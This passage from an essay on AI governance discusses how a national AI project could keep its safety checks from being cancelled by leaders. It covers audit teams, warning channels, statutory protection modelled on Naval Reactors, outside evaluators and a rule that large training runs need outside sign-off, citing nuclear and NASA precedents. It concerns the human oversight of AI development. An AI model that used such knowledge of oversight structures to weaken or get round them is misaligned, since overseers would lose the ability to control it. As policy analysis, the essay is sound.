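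An audit team would look for ways the project's safety methods might fail. It would be separate from the team that estimates the chance of catastrophe and from the parallel teams researching alignment. Urgent warnings would go directly to the project's leaders through a system modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. At OpenAI, the people who led the response in July 2026 had still not learned the significance of a warning from May.

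These measures cover every step of error correction, but they help most with reporting and acceptance. They help less with noticing, because the board can only judge the evidence it receives. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. That conclusion is right given the design, but pausing would also be the design's hardest test, because the board would have to stop a national project when its staff could not prove a model safe. The NRC's experience also suggests that few junior staff would use the power to stop a run unless the first people who used it kept their jobs and prospects.

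### Could the project's leaders switch the checks off?

Even the successful programs support Forethought's objection that leaders can cancel an internal check but not a competitor. In 1996 and 1997 the weapons laboratories had two independent teams re-examine one warhead in depth. It was the most thorough review of its kind since nuclear testing ended, but the program replaced it with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome, a decision that required no bad motive. NASA's leaders never gave their safety office full authority, and they also had no competitor whose stricter practice might have embarrassed them.

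Law can make a check harder to remove. A presidential order established the structure of Naval Reactors, and Congress then wrote it into law. Its director serves for eight years and has direct access to the heads of both the Navy and the Department of Energy. If one department wanted to weaken the organisation, the director could appeal to the other. An AI project could similarly have a head of safety who served longer than a presidential term and answered to more than one part of the government.

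But a president may not respect the law's intention. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners, four years before his term ended. A board appointed in the same way could lose its most sceptical member just before an important vote. A legislature can also repeal a law, and a government that thinks it is winning an AI race may get enough votes to do so.

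Outside evaluators add a different kind of protection because they work for someone else and can tell the public if they lose access. Kokotajlo's proposals for publishing safety cases would give them more material to examine. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for qualified board members at places such as METR and Redwood Research, though anyone who joined the board would no longer be an outsider. Evaluators would be hardest to remove if the law set their access and budget and let them publish, and if they reported to several governments or to a legislature as well as to the project.

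Competitors are less permanent than the objection assumes, since they can merge, fail or fall so far behind that they no longer understand the leader's models. But they do not all disappear because one director or president finds them inconvenient. The best substitute for competitors would be a rule that stops work by default, as the Navy's does. If the project's data centres legally needed an outside body's signature to start a large training run, leaders who stopped cooperating with that body would lose their permission to train. They would have to break the law or persuade a legislature to change it, and either would be much harder to do quietly than cancelling a review.
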